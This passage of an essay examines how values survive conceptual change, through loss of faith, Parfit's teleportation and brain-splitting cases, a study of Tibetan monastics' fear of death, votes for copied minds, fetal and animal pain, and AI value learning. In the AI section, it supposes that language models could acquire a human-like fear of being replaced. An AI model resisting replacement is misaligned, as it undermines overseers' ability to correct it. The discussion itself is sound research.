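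A former believer who gives to charity could fit any of these explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to interview believers about their reasons before any of them lost faith, follow them for years, and look beyond the donations:

| If the value ... | Reasons people give for it | Effect of a reminder just before they choose | New cases in which the old and new reasons conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
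| was translated | Change from God's will to something else | Little or none | People follow the new reason |
| never depended on the belief | Had little to do with God even before | Little or none | No conflict arises, because the reason hasn't changed |
| stays apart from the new belief | Change in what people say, but not in what guides them | People may change what they do | People follow the old reason until someone points out the conflict |

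Assisted dying would be a useful test. Suppose a believer opposes it because life belongs to God, and later says that life matters because of what it is like for the person living it. If she has translated the value, her view of some requests to die should change. If she still opposes all of them and can't say why, her new belief may not be affecting her judgement. But she could have another reason, such as a fear that families will pressure elderly relatives, so the researchers would need to ask about such reasons beforehand.

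A similar study of free will could compare people who have doubted it for years with people who believe in it. Both groups would play a game with real money and decide how much to punish a cheat. Punishment could prevent further cheating in some rounds but would do no good in others. If the sceptics now punish to prevent harm rather than to give people what they deserve, they should punish less than the believers in the rounds where punishment does no good. If they do punish in those rounds but stop when reminded of their own view, they probably hadn't been applying it to their conduct.

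One person could easily fit all three explanations. A woman who leaves her church may stop keeping the Sabbath but stay honest for the same reasons as before. She may come to value her body as her own rather than God's, and still feel guilty about sex that she no longer thinks is wrong. She might tell an interviewer that her values survived the loss of her faith, and she would be mostly right, though no single method would explain how she kept them.

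## The self: copies, teleportation and the Buddhist denial

Dai observed in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* that to be selfish, a person needs only the SELF label in her everyday world model and doesn't have to know what a self is. A woman who leaves her church, for example, may not know which of her values came from God, but she can still tell which person in the room is herself. Dai noted elsewhere that nobody starts life with a description of himself in his brain, and a reader replied that people can pick themselves out by pointing.

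An agent that models only particles would need a description that picks itself out, and this is hard to write. A description of the exact arrangement of its particles would no longer fit it a second later, but one loose enough to allow for ordinary change might also fit other things.

### One prize and two copies

People would have the same trouble if someone could copy them. Suppose that while Anna sleeps tonight, a machine will record every detail of her body, destroy it and build two perfect copies, Left and Right, who will wake up in separate rooms. Anna is entirely selfish. This evening she can do some dull work, which she dislikes as much as losing £60, and in return Left will get £100 in the morning. Should she do the work?

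Her label picks out one person this evening, but she has never had to decide what it picks out when two people wake up remembering her evening. At least three rules fit everything she has done so far:

| Who counts as SELF tomorrow | What £100 for Left is worth to Anna | Does she do the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Only someone with her present body | £0 | No |
| Anyone who remembers being her, each counting in full | £100 | Yes |
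| Anyone who remembers being her, with her concern shared equally among them | £50 | No |

The three rules agree on every ordinary morning, so nothing in Anna's past shows which one she was following. The third rule resembles de Blanc's averaging, which gave the corridor's new middle cell a value of about a half.

Choosing a rule this evening doesn't solve the problem. Left and Right will wake up with the same memories and the same selfishness, but each will want the money for itself. Under the second rule, Anna would rather Right got £150 than Left got £100, but if Left makes that choice in the morning, it will take the £100.

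### Parfit divides in two

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that most people have false beliefs about their own nature, and that seeing the truth should change what they think they have reason to do. His best-known example is the Teletransporter, a machine much like Anna's. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he describes how it destroys his body on Earth while recording the exact state of every cell, and another machine on Mars builds a perfect copy out of new material. Some people think this is merely the fastest way to travel, while others think pressing the button is a terrible mistake.

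Parfit thought that both sides tend to assume there must be a fact about whether the person on Mars is him, beyond the facts about bodies, brains and experiences. A soul would supply such a fact. He thought there could have been evidence for souls, for instance if people regularly remembered details of a dead stranger's life that historians could confirm. Since there is no good evidence of this kind, he accepted reductionism. The Stanford lecture notes *Can you be selfish without a self?* quote his definition of it, that a person's identity over time "just consists in the holding of certain more particular facts".

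To show how odd this is, Parfit imagined a long series of operations. In the first, surgeons replace none of his cells, and in each later one they replace a few more with cells modelled on those of the film star Greta Garbo, until the last produces someone exactly like her. It is hard to believe that any one handful of cells makes the difference between Parfit and somebody else. But if none does, then the question "will that be me?" has no answer in the middle of the series, even for someone who knows everything that will happen.

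Parfit imagines a different operation to argue that identity isn't what matters. His body is dying, and surgeons transplant half of his brain into the body of each of his two identical brothers. He assumes that either half could support his whole mental life.

1. If only one half of the brain survived the operation, he would survive, since people have lived on after losing much of one hemisphere.
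2. When both halves survive, each of the two people is related to him just as that single survivor would have been.
3. They can't both be him, because they are two different people, and nothing favours one over the other. So neither is him.
4. Yet this is hardly as bad as dying. The operation has succeeded twice, and a double success can't be a failure.

So something less than identity gives him what he wanted from survival. Parfit called it relation R, which consists of psychological connectedness (direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention) and psychological continuity (overlapping chains of such links). A person can have relation R to two people at once, and connectedness comes in degrees. Parfit (1993) added that continuity is transitive only when traced in one direction in time. The man before the operation is continuous with both of the people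 after it, but they are not continuous with each other.

Anthony Brueckner pointed out a gap in the argument, and Parfit discussed it in the same 1993 reply. If R can hold between one person and two others while identity can't, then R and identity are different relations, but Parfit still has to show that R is the one that matters. He has to do so in step 4, which relies on a judgement about value.

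David Lewis rejected step 3 instead. In 1976 he suggested that there were two people all along, who shared a body and every thought until the operation separated them. This preserves the idea that identity matters, but it makes the number of people in a room depend on future surgery. It also means that Anna's label was already ambiguous this evening, before the machine did anything to her.

In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) claimed only that giving up the false beliefs might affect some of people's emotions and moral principles. He found the change consoling. He cared more about other people and less about his own death, which would only break some links between his present experiences and later ones. He thought one could defend the extreme claim that people must lose all special concern for their own futures, but also the more moderate claim that R gives a reason for such concern. On the moderate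 claim, Anna should care about both copies. That doesn't settle whether her concern doubles or divides, so she still can't choose between the last two rows of the table.

### Johnston's reply

The philosopher Mark Johnston replied in *Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves* (1997) that Parfit had misunderstood what supports self-concern. People care about their own futures, their friends and their families without first establishing that souls exist, and their practical reasoning starts from this concern. Someone who dreads tomorrow's operation because it will hurt him has a good reason, and he doesn't need a theory of what makes tomorrow's patient him. He may also believe in a soul, but his concern never depended on that belief for its justification, so it is no less justified if he gives the belief up. Strawson had defended resentment in much the same way against the claim that determinism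 undermines it.

Johnston also attacked Parfit's step from "identity consists only in these other facts" to "only these other facts matter". If everything is physical, every fact about a person consists in facts about particles, and no movement of a particle matters in itself. Johnston said that by Parfit's reasoning nothing would matter, including pain and friendship. He thought it more sensible to reason in the other direction, so that the particles matter because of what they make up.

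This is the same disagreement as the one about warmth, applied to the self. Johnston holds that a discovery about what selves are made of should not change self-concern, which is close to Yudkowsky's advice to rescue a value by default. For Parfit, the belief in a deep further fact was more like the belief in caloric. He thought it was false, and that people should give up the part of their self-concern that depended on it.

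Parfit replied that his reasoning doesn't extend to the particles, because it applies only where the extra fact is really about the use of a word. Learning that Left will be in pain tells Anna something about Left, but once she knows everything that will happen to Left and Right, calling one of them "Anna" tells her nothing more about them. This seems a good answer to the charge that nothing would matter, but Parfit still has to show that "will it be me?" is a question about a word. Many people can't believe that when they imagine standing in front of the machine, and Parfit admitted that he sometimes found his own view hard to believe.

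Johnston seems right about ordinary life, where one person goes to bed and one wakes up, but his argument helps Anna less. He accepted that if a person divided, it would be reasonable to extend self-concern to both resulting people, and he denied that such a rare exception shows what matters the rest of the time. But a practice that starts from ordinary concern has no rule for dividing that concern between them.

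In his later book *Surviving Death* (2010), Johnston went further and argued that which future people count as oneself depends partly on whom one is disposed to identify with. To identify with someone, in his sense, is to take that person's expected interests as default starting points for one's own reasoning. If so, Anna can't discover which row of the table is right, because her own dispositions help determine the answer.

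### Monks and the fear of death

Parfit thought that the Buddha would have agreed with him, and Buddhist philosophers had made a similar prediction long before. They held that people fear death because they have the illusion of a lasting self, so losing the illusion should lessen the fear. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, tested this by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monastics at two places in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans recruited online. They also asked 30 senior Buddhist scholars to answer some of the questions as a good Buddhist should.

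A survey of 520 people, including 60 monastics, measured beliefs about the self. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how connected they would be with the person they expected to be in a week, a year and five years, with 100 meaning exactly the same. They also rated from 1 to 7 whether some core of them stays the same throughout life. Larger groups, including 300 monastics, then completed a questionnaire about what frightened them about dying a year from now. Four of its 31 items concerned the destruction of the self.

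In the last task, each participant imagined having six months to live and one dose of medicine that would add another six. They could take it or give it to a stranger with the same disease. Participants made this choice ten times, as the extra life for the stranger rose from a month or less to more than five years. The researchers gave this task to 240 monastics, 240 Hindus and 701 Americans, but not to the lay Buddhists.

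| Group | Connection with future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Never gave up the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | – |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | – |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (nonreligious) | 26% (Christian), 31% (nonreligious) |

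The monastics denied the self about as firmly as the scholars said they should. Every one of them rated their connection to the person they would be in five years as zero. On a checklist of reasons not to fear death, 95% of them ticked that no self stays the same over time anyway. Yet they feared the destruction of the self far more than the other groups did. The scholars thought a good Buddhist would score 2.23 on that fear. Nearly three quarters of the monastics would have kept six months of life for themselves even if giving it up would have given a stranger more than five years.

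The monastics' overall scores on the fear-of-death questionnaire resembled those of most other groups, so their extra fear was specifically of losing the self, which they said did not exist. They believed in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups did, so weaker belief in one does not explain this fear.

Nichols and colleagues considered several other explanations. The monastics may have been more honest about the medicine, but that would mean all three comparison groups were less honest, and it is far from obvious which answer looks better. The monastics may also have thought that their lives would do more good than a random stranger's. This explanation deserves more weight than it first appears to, since Tibetan teaching treats a human life with the chance to practise as rare and precious. The researchers suggest testing it by making the stranger a fellow Buddhist. The task also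 has a weakness, because a participant who ticked "myself" down the whole page without thinking would get the same score as the participant most determined to live.

They favour the explanation that, whatever the monastics said about the self, they kept a strong sense of being the same person through life. When people remember a first kiss, it seems to them that they were there, however much they have changed. Tibetan autobiographies express the same feeling. In the most famous one, Milarepa describes his grief on finding human bones in his old home and realising that they were his mother's. The monastics may have given up only the more abstract idea of a self that passes from one life to the next. Death would then threaten the only self they still felt they had, whereas Christians and Hindus expect a soul to survive.

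Buddhist philosophers distinguish between a belief in the self that people learn from doctrine and can be argued out of, and an innate one that only long meditation can remove. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators, so the result doesn't refute the Buddhist prediction for people who have meditated for decades. It also covers only one Buddhist tradition. In a related paper on Buddhist culture and attitudes to death, the same four researchers, including Garfield and Nichols, had reported effects that were often significant but not always the expected ones.

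A reader of *Ontological Crisis in Humans* had guessed at something like this in 2012. He wrote that many Buddhists have persuaded themselves that they don't exist, though some may only believe that they believe it. Another reader objected that Buddhism denies only an unchanging self and accepts a changing stream of mental events. If so, the doctrine is close to Parfit's, and the monastics had less to give up than the first reader supposed.

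The pattern resembles the one among the professors who hesitated over plants, except that here the old concept seems to guide what people fear and what they would keep. That is better evidence for Dai's guess than any experiment on reaction times, although the medicine was imaginary and the study compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned the doctrine. The pattern also fits Johnston's claim that self-concern doesn't depend on a theory of the self. But he would have expected the doctrine to make little difference, and his view doesn't explain why the people who believed the doctrine most firmly were the most afraid.

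### What philosophers say about the machine

Parfit's arguments have been famous for forty years, so specialists have had time to agree about them. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, they did not:

| Case | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teletransporter that uses new matter | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| A digital emulation replaces the brain | 28% | 54% | 18% |

When asked what personal identity consists in, 44% of philosophers chose a psychological view, 19% a biological one and 15% a further fact. A psychological view seems to favour survival in the teletransporter, since the person on Mars has all the traveller's memories and plans. Fewer philosophers chose survival than chose a psychological view, so some who hold that view must either also require that the memories and plans be caused in the right way or have trouble applying their own theory.

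The survey asked about survival, but Parfit denied that survival in the strict sense is what matters. A philosopher who agrees with him could answer "death" and still step into the machine without worry. The figures therefore show that specialists disagree about how to apply the old concept, but not how many of them would still let it guide their choices.

The disagreement about what we are also affects what counts as human extinction. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks who "we" are when people discuss threats to humanity's survival. If we are organisms of the species *Homo sapiens*, we would be extinct in a future inhabited only by digital minds. If we are minds, some digital minds might be among us, and such a future might not count as our extinction. Sauchelli points out that writers on these risks often leave this open, and that a useful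 definition of "we" must include our descendants but exclude a dangerous AI that has replaced them. An AI instructed to keep humanity alive would have to apply some such definition.

### Votes for copies and merged minds

One of Dai's readers pointed out that his claim that present habits would fail for copied and merged minds also applies to politics. Anyone who wants to weigh everyone's views equally, whether by an ordinary election or by working out what everyone would want if they knew more and had thought longer, must decide how many votes a person with a thousand copies gets.

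A small election shows the difficulty. A town of a hundred people supports a new bridge by 60 votes to 40. Before the vote, one opponent makes thirty copies of herself, and the bridge loses by 70 to 60. The town could prevent this by giving the woman and her copies one vote between them. But if the copies then live separately for twenty years, marry and change their minds about the bridge, each still has only a thirty-first of a vote, which seems unfair to people with lives of their own. If a supporter and an opponent merge into one mind, the town must also decide whether that mind has one vote or two, and what happens to the second vote if the mind later splits.

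The reader concluded that many modern values assume that nobody can divide, copy or merge a mind. For such cases, another reader in the same discussion suggested asking repeatedly why one cares about a concept until one reaches something that translates in only one way. This method helps with the bridge, because equal votes protect people from being ignored and stop anyone from gaining power unfairly, and the town can serve both purposes by letting copies vote only after they have lived apart for some years. The number of years would be arbitrary, as is a voting age of eighteen.

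The method helps Anna less. If she wants tomorrow to come so that someone can finish her novel, either copy will do, and the second adds little. If she wants to spend the prize herself, asking why leads back to the label. Dai's claim therefore looks too strong for public rules, which people can rewrite for a purpose, and about right for each person's concern for their own future. A generation that grew up with copying might find one of the rules in Anna's table obvious, but another such generation might settle on a different one.

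### What an AI system learns to call "I"

Software is already copied routinely, and the same language model, a program trained to continue text, can hold many conversations at once. In *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, Jan Kulveit (2025) argues that people are teaching such systems a human notion of self that doesn't fit them. He wrote the essay with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, and parts of it are in the model's voice. The word "I" is almost never ambiguous in this way for a human speaker, but when Claude produces it, it might refer to a single response, the whole conversation, the stored numbers that generate every conversation, or the series of Claude models.

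Kulveit, who works on AI alignment, describes a feedback loop that starts with people's assumptions about what an AI system is. The system predicts text well, so it behaves as they expect, which confirms their assumptions. Records of these exchanges enter the training data for later systems, which may eventually acquire something like a human self, including a fear of being replaced. He worries that developers could reproduce this needless anxiety in enormous numbers of digital minds.

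He thinks that people who care about AI welfare may be especially likely to cause this, because they infer from animals and humans that ending a mind must harm it. He has a similar worry about those who want AI systems to own property and sign contracts, since this would tie each system's survival to its success in the market. He would prefer people to treat their assumptions as tentative and look for concepts that suit the systems.

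Kulveit offers no experiment showing that the loop operates. He also concedes that some kind of self-model probably develops in any agent, and that having goals may by itself create a drive to persist. If so, part of what he fears would appear without any human example. But his main point still holds, because an AI developer, unlike Anna, can influence which rule a system follows before it has spent a lifetime following one.

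Another problem is that the essay, in the model's voice, describes Claude as naturally embodying the Buddhist idea of non-self. Those words may reflect the expectations of a co-author who was interested in Buddhism, since Kulveit himself says that a system tends to match what people expect of it. He partly recognises the problem, and warns readers not to treat the words as the model's preferences or instruct a system to answer as an enlightened being. The monastics give a reason to take that warning seriously, because they denied the self on every measure and still kept the medicine. Developers who want to know whether a system has a human-like attachment to itself would have to watch what it does when someone is about to replace it.

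## Pain in fetuses and animals

Nobody can copy Anna yet, so she can put off deciding which copy to care about. Decisions about pain in fetuses and animals, Dai's other example, are harder to put off because surgeons already operate on fetuses and cooks already boil lobsters. People ordinarily think of pain as a single quantity, but scientists who study it have found several different things.

### What a pain is made of

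In nociception, nerve endings detect damaging heat, pressure or chemicals and send signals towards the brain. This can happen in someone who feels nothing, such as a patient under general anaesthetic whose heart rate rises as the surgeon cuts. A person who is awake normally also has a sensation with a place and a quality, such as a sharp pricking in the thumb. They normally find it unpleasant, know that they are in pain, and respond, for example by pulling the hand away.

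A rare condition called pain asymbolia suggests that people can feel pain without finding it unpleasant. The Viennese doctors Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described it in 1928. Their patient, a woman with brain damage, agreed that pinpricks hurt but didn't seem to mind them. Some people with the condition smile during pain tests or hold out a hand for more. Marcelo Berthier and colleagues studied six patients in 1988 and found that they could recognise painful stimuli but didn't show normal distress. All six had damage to the insula, a fold of the brain's outer layer.

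Berthier's patients also reacted little to threatening gestures. The philosopher Colin Klein therefore thinks they have lost their general concern for what happens to their own bodies. On his view, we can learn less about the components of pain from asymbolia than people have supposed, though it still shows that someone can feel a pain without being troubled by it.

Markus Ploner and colleagues reported roughly the reverse in 1999. A stroke had damaged the areas of a man's brain that register touch on his left side. When a laser heated his left hand, he had a clearly unpleasant feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, and wanted to avoid it, but he couldn't say whether it was hot or sharp. This is only one case, but his experience is hard to describe with a single number for pain.

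In an ordinary burn, all these components occur together, so people don't have to decide which of them makes it bad, as they do with asymbolia. Most people would probably say that a woman with asymbolia who smiles at a pinprick isn't suffering, which suggests that they cared about the unpleasantness all along. That looks like a small success in carrying a value into new concepts, but it doesn't settle what unpleasantness is, or whether a creature has to be self-aware to feel it.

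### Has anyone reduced an apple?

One of Dai's readers thought that such progress could in principle continue until values were stated in terms of physics and logic. He held that everything real can be reduced to these, so anyone whose values refer only to real things can restate those values this way. Dai asked whether anyone had ever completed such a reduction, even for apples, which would require sorting every possible arrangement of particles into those with an apple on the table and those without.

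Little depends on whether Dai's marble apple counts as an apple. But if two doctors disagree about whether a patient's state counts as pain, one may give her morphine while the other withholds it.

The reader conceded that nobody had reduced a concept that matters to our values all the way to physics, but he replied that people had managed partial reductions and that nothing ruled out a complete one. He compared people to the pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who approve of a heap only if it contains a prime number of pebbles, though they have no concept of a prime number. An outsider who listened to them argue about heaps could work out the rule their arguments approximated. He thought human moral arguments also approximate something definite.

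Dai answered that the pebblesorters' reasoning is close to exactly one well-behaved system, and that this system's verdicts don't depend on the order in which one hears the arguments. He wasn't sure that either condition holds for morality, and he asked why anyone should expect moral reasoning to produce a precise definition of pain. The smiling patient gives the reader limited support. But he also claimed to have solved the moral value of animals to his own satisfaction, and when someone asked for the solution, he replied without giving it.

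### A sliding scale

Another reader asked Dai for an example of a serious moral problem of this kind that people have today. Dai offered the question of when a fetus or baby becomes capable of feeling pain that matters morally, and the same question about animals. The reader saw no crisis in either. He said that a fetus's pain gradually starts to matter somewhere between a blob of cells and a newborn baby. He disapproved of torturing animals for fun but accepted farming and medical testing.

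Someone else replied that the scale is easy to accept but harder to put numbers on, and asked at how many months the suffering of 100 fetuses equals that of one newborn. The first reader asked how many people had ever needed that calculation.

Hardly anyone has, but trying it shows that the reader's answer is ambiguous. Suppose a needle causes a newborn 10 units of pain, and 100 fetuses at 20 weeks are each a fifth of the way along the scale. The fifth could be a probability. Since the fetuses have much the same biology, there would then be a one-in-five chance that the needle hurts all of them, for a total of 1,000 units, and otherwise it would hurt none. Or the fifth could be a degree, so that each fetus certainly has a state one-fifth as bad as the newborn's pain, for a total of 200. The expected total is 200 either way, but if the fifth is a probability, research could change the answer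 to 1,000 or zero, while if it is a degree, there is nothing more to discover. The corridor robot's 0.496 has the same ambiguity.

A third reader did propose a formula. He valued other agents according to how much they resemble him:

U(me) + (|AGENT ∩ ME| / |ME|) × U(agent)

Here ME is the set of his own actions, thoughts and experiences, and AGENT is the same set for the other being. If a fetus shares a hundredth of his, its welfare gets a hundredth of the weight of his own. The formula is explicit, but to count the shared experiences, he must already know whether the fetus's reaction to a needle is an experience of pain. The formula would also give little weight to an octopus in agony, only because its life is so different from his.

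### Twelve weeks or twenty-eight

The psychologist Stuart Derbyshire has written about fetal pain for more than thirty years and has changed his mind. In 1999 he thought that anything worthy of the name "pain" needed about twelve months of brain development after birth, as Dominsky and Solt (2026), in *Fetal Pain*, recount. In 2020 he and John Bockmann, who disagrees with him about abortion, argued that a fetus might feel pain much earlier. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, the British professional body, reviewed the evidence in 2022 and was more sceptical. Derbyshire returned to the question in 2026, in *If we cannot be sure about fetal pain, what should we do?*

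| Position | Age at which pain might begin | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Derbyshire, 1999 | About a year after birth | A mind that can reflect on what it feels |
| Derbyshire and Bockmann, 2020 | Possibly 12 weeks of pregnancy | Links from the thalamus to the subplate, or activity in deeper structures |
| Royal College, 2022 | Unlikely before 28 weeks | A cortex that receives signals from the senses |
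| Derbyshire, 2026 | Possibly around 18 weeks | Structures below the cortex |

The cortex is the brain's outer layer, and the thalamus is a relay station deep inside. The subplate is a temporary layer under the developing cortex, where neurons stay before moving up to their final positions. Fibres from the thalamus reach the subplate from about 12 weeks but enter the cortex only at about 23 or 24 weeks.

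All parties agree that a fetus reacts to injury well before 28 weeks. In experiments from the 1990s that Dominsky and Solt describe, doctors put a needle into a vein inside the fetus's liver, where there are nerves, or into the umbilical cord at the placenta, where there are none. Stress hormones rose only when the needle went into the liver, and they rose less when doctors gave the fetus an opioid beforehand. So nociception works by about 18 to 20 weeks, but it may occur without any feeling, like the reaction of the anaesthetised patient.

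Derbyshire and Bockmann argued that the cortex might not be necessary for pain. They cited a man who still felt pain although disease had destroyed much of his insula and other regions that researchers associate with pain. They also cited two people who were born unable to feel pain but whose brains showed the usual activity when researchers applied a stimulus that would normally hurt. Neither study quite supports the conclusion. The man had lost only parts of his cortex, and the other two cases show that the activity isn't enough for pain, not that pain can occur without a cortex.

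The subplate evidence comes from young ferrets, in which sounds activated the subplate in an orderly map much like the later one in the cortex. Derbyshire and Bockmann expected something similar for touch. By contrast, Fitzgerald (2024), in *RCOG update on fetal awareness*, explains the Royal College's view that these early connections guide the growth of the cortex and don't carry sensations.

Fitzgerald also relies on premature babies, whom researchers can observe directly. In babies born before 28 weeks, a heel prick for a blood test produced no specific change in movement, and a nappy change had more effect. Babies' facial expressions differed between the prick and a harmless touch only from about 33 weeks. This is evidence that the younger babies' pain systems couldn't tell injury from touch, but it doesn't quite show that they felt nothing. They may have disliked both, or lacked the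 facial control to show a difference.

The two sides mean almost the same thing by "pain". Derbyshire and Bockmann described a pain that "just is", with no further understanding of it. According to Fitzgerald, the Royal College looked for the most immediate and limited experience. They disagree mainly about which structures can produce that experience.

Derbyshire's change of mind was partly about the concept of pain. Until 2020, the standard definition from the International Association for the Study of Pain added that each person learns to use the word through early experiences of injury. In *what we can say about fetal pain*, Derbyshire explains that he and Bockmann agreed that fetal pain could not fit that definition, since a fetus can't have a self-conscious, reflective experience. Anyone who kept to the old definition could have concluded that fetuses don't feel pain without studying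 their brains. The association's current definition drops the requirement to learn the word and adds that a creature may be in pain even if it can't communicate.

### Eight criteria for a crab

Octopuses and crabs have brains so unlike ours that looking for a cortex is no help. In 2021 Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, led a review of about 300 studies for the British government. His team asked whether cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and decapods (crabs, lobsters and shrimps) are sentient, meaning that they can have feelings such as pain, pleasure or hunger. They used eight criteria:

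1. The animal has nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damage.
2. Parts of its brain combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those parts.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or similar chemicals in its own body change how it responds to injury.
5. It weighs an injury or threat against a possible reward.
6. It protects or tends the injured part of its body.
7. It learns new associations with harmful events, beyond simply getting used to them or becoming more sensitive.
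8. When injured, it values a painkiller or anaesthetic.

Birch's team rated how confident they were that each group of animals met each criterion, from very low to very high, based on the amount and quality of the research. High or very high confidence on at least seven criteria counted as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong, and three or four as substantial. Octopuses reached seven and true crabs five. Other groups scored lower, often because nobody had done the experiments, so the team recommended that the law protect all cephalopods and decapods.

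Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel's work on hermit crabs shows how researchers can test the fifth criterion. They gave the crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Crabs in a less preferred type of shell moved out at weaker shocks than crabs in a preferred type. A simple reflex would presumably not depend on the quality of the shell. Robyn Crook's work on octopuses bears on the eighth criterion. Octopuses that she injected with acid tended the wound and avoided the chamber where they had received the injection. They then came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic, while uninjured octopuses did not.

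These experiments test whether an animal minds pain, which is the component that asymbolia seems to remove. Most of Birch's other criteria concern nociception or behaviour, and none requires an animal to know that it is in pain. The review therefore uses a particular successor to the everyday concept of pain, feelings that are bad for whoever has them. That choice is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the hermit crab results.

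The criteria are also hard to apply to fetuses. A 20-week fetus has nociceptors, and an opioid reduces its stress response, which is close to the fourth criterion. But it can't take behavioral tests that involve leaving a shell or choosing a chamber, so a low score would be weak evidence about what it feels.

The government had already proposed a law on sentience, and it added cephalopods and decapods after the review. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have paid due regard to how their policies affect animals' welfare. Ministers must respond to Parliament within three months. The Act doesn't ban boiling lobsters alive, but in its December 2025 animal welfare strategy for England, the government called live boiling an unacceptable way to kill decapods and promised guidance on the alternatives.

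### What more research could settle

Some of these disagreements are about ordinary facts that researchers could find out, such as whether the human subplate contains a map of the body and whether lobsters make the same trade-offs as hermit crabs. Surprising answers would give both the Royal College and Derbyshire reason to change their views.

Even if the whole wiring diagram were known, people could still ask whether pain requires somebody who knows they are in pain, and whether a moment of unpleasantness matters if the creature can't remember or expect anything. Derbyshire and Bockmann admitted that one can argue that unreflective pain has no moral importance, but replied that acting as though this were certain would be reckless. Their reply addresses how to act when in doubt, and doesn't show which successor concept people should value.

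The hardest question lies between these, and it is whether a given brain state feels like anything. Derbyshire writes that he and Bockmann thought people rely too heavily on neuroscience here, because nobody knows how nerve activity becomes experience. There may be a fact that no one can observe, or there may be no fact in the borderline cases, just as there was none about whether the robot's middle cell was the old third cell. Researchers can't easily tell these two possibilities apart. Dai's claim that the problem is unsolved seems right in either case, though the reader who believed in partial reductions can fairly say that the problem is smaller than it was in 1928.

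### Acting before the concept is clear

In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch proposed that in the meantime people should take precautions in proportion to the risk whenever there is a realistic possibility that a creature is sentient. Panels of ordinary citizens should judge which precautions are proportionate. Creatures for which the evidence is weaker become priorities for investigation. According to a blog post on the book, *the edge of sentience in humans* (2024), Birch admits that the standard for a realistic possibility is unavoidably subjective. He also thinks that abortion rights should rest on a woman's control of her own body rather than on when a fetus becomes sentient, so that neither side has to wait for the neuroscience.

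Precaution works well for lobsters, because stunning one before boiling it takes only a little time and equipment, and boiling it alive may cause terrible pain. Derbyshire objects that precaution is a clear guide only when the possible harms are that unequal. Injecting painkiller into a fetus can puncture a blood vessel or slow the heart, and in rare cases the fetus dies, so it isn't obvious whether a cautious surgeon would give the injection.

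Surgeons often give fetuses painkillers for reasons that don't depend on whether a fetus can feel pain. Dominsky and Solt distinguish three purposes of painkillers in fetal surgery: to prevent possible suffering, to reduce the stress response, and to keep the fetus stable and still. Only the first requires a fetus that can feel. The American specialists' society considers conscious pain unlikely at the ages when many of these operations take place, yet it suggests opioids during invasive surgery for the other two purposes. Operations on newborns changed in a similar way in the 1980s. Trials showed that babies did far better with proper anaesthesia, which was reason enough to use it whether or not they consciously felt pain.

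This is a sensible practice for a hospital, but it is close to what Dai suspected people do. The surgeons keep their old concept of pain and find another reason to act, so they never have to say which patterns of nerve activity are bad.

In an abortion, the other reasons for giving the fetus painkillers don't apply, because no one is trying to improve its later health. Derbyshire and Bockmann agreed in 2020 that doctors and women could reasonably consider painkillers for the fetus in later abortions. But one of them wanted to leave the decision to the people involved, and the other wanted painkillers to be standard in the second trimester. Derbyshire's journal article *Assessing fetal and neonatal pain* (2026) warns that some interventions may mainly reassure the people giving them.

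Birch's criteria partly resolve the crisis by breaking an unmanageable question into smaller ones that experiments can answer, and by making the choice of successor concept explicit enough to debate. Precaution instead guides what people do while they don't know whether a creature suffers, and it assumes that they know well enough what suffering is. They can drop the precaution once someone finds the missing fact, but if they still have to decide which states to care about, no experiment can settle when to drop it.

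## First design: copy the way people adapt their values

Surgeons can give a fetus painkillers without deciding what pain is, because they have other reasons to do so. A very capable AI would face many more such cases, often without other reasons to guide its choice. If de Blanc was right that people have a method for handling these cases, the AI's designers could copy it without resolving the philosophical questions themselves.

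To use this design, researchers must find cases in which people adapted their values successfully, isolate the mechanism that made this possible, show that it also works in unfamiliar cases, and build it into a learning system.

### Who owns the air above a chicken farm

One promising case comes from American property law. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, recounts that a landowner traditionally owned everything above his land, to an indefinite height. Before aeroplanes, nobody had to decide how far up that went. Congress later declared the air a public highway, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed, because otherwise every flight across the country would expose the airline to countless lawsuits.

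Military aircraft were passing 83 feet above the land of Thomas Causby, the chicken farmer who had brought the case, and about 150 of his chickens had died after flying into walls in fright. The Court held that he still owned as much of the air as he needed to use his land, and that the government owed him compensation.

This case does better on the four questions than most of the human cases so far. The value depended on the concept of ownership, which did change. The value survived in a narrower form, and hardly anyone now thinks that an airliner trespasses on the farms below. People also seem to have reached the result by asking what ownership was for. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that human values have a rational structure from which one can infer further values, so an AI that knew why farmers care about their land might have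 worked out the Court's answer.

But owning land is largely a means to other things, such as keeping chickens. Pain is bad in itself, or at least not only because it interferes with some further purpose, so asking what the concept of pain is for helps less.

### The only working example

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that AI alignment researchers were neglecting their best evidence. People are the only known general intelligences, and they care about real things, such as their dogs and their friends. Some care about diamonds, though researchers have struggled to describe a program that would, even in theory. There must be a causal explanation of how people came to care about these things, and researchers could find it. A researcher who starts from an imagined machine may instead be working on a problem that has no neat solution.

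Turner and Pope compare people to protein computers left behind by visiting aliens. In their thought experiment, the aliens solved the alignment problem long ago by training these computers, perhaps with fairly crude rewards, but have forgotten the details. Any alignment researcher would surely want to study the few billion computers they left, even without a promise that the method works for smarter machines.

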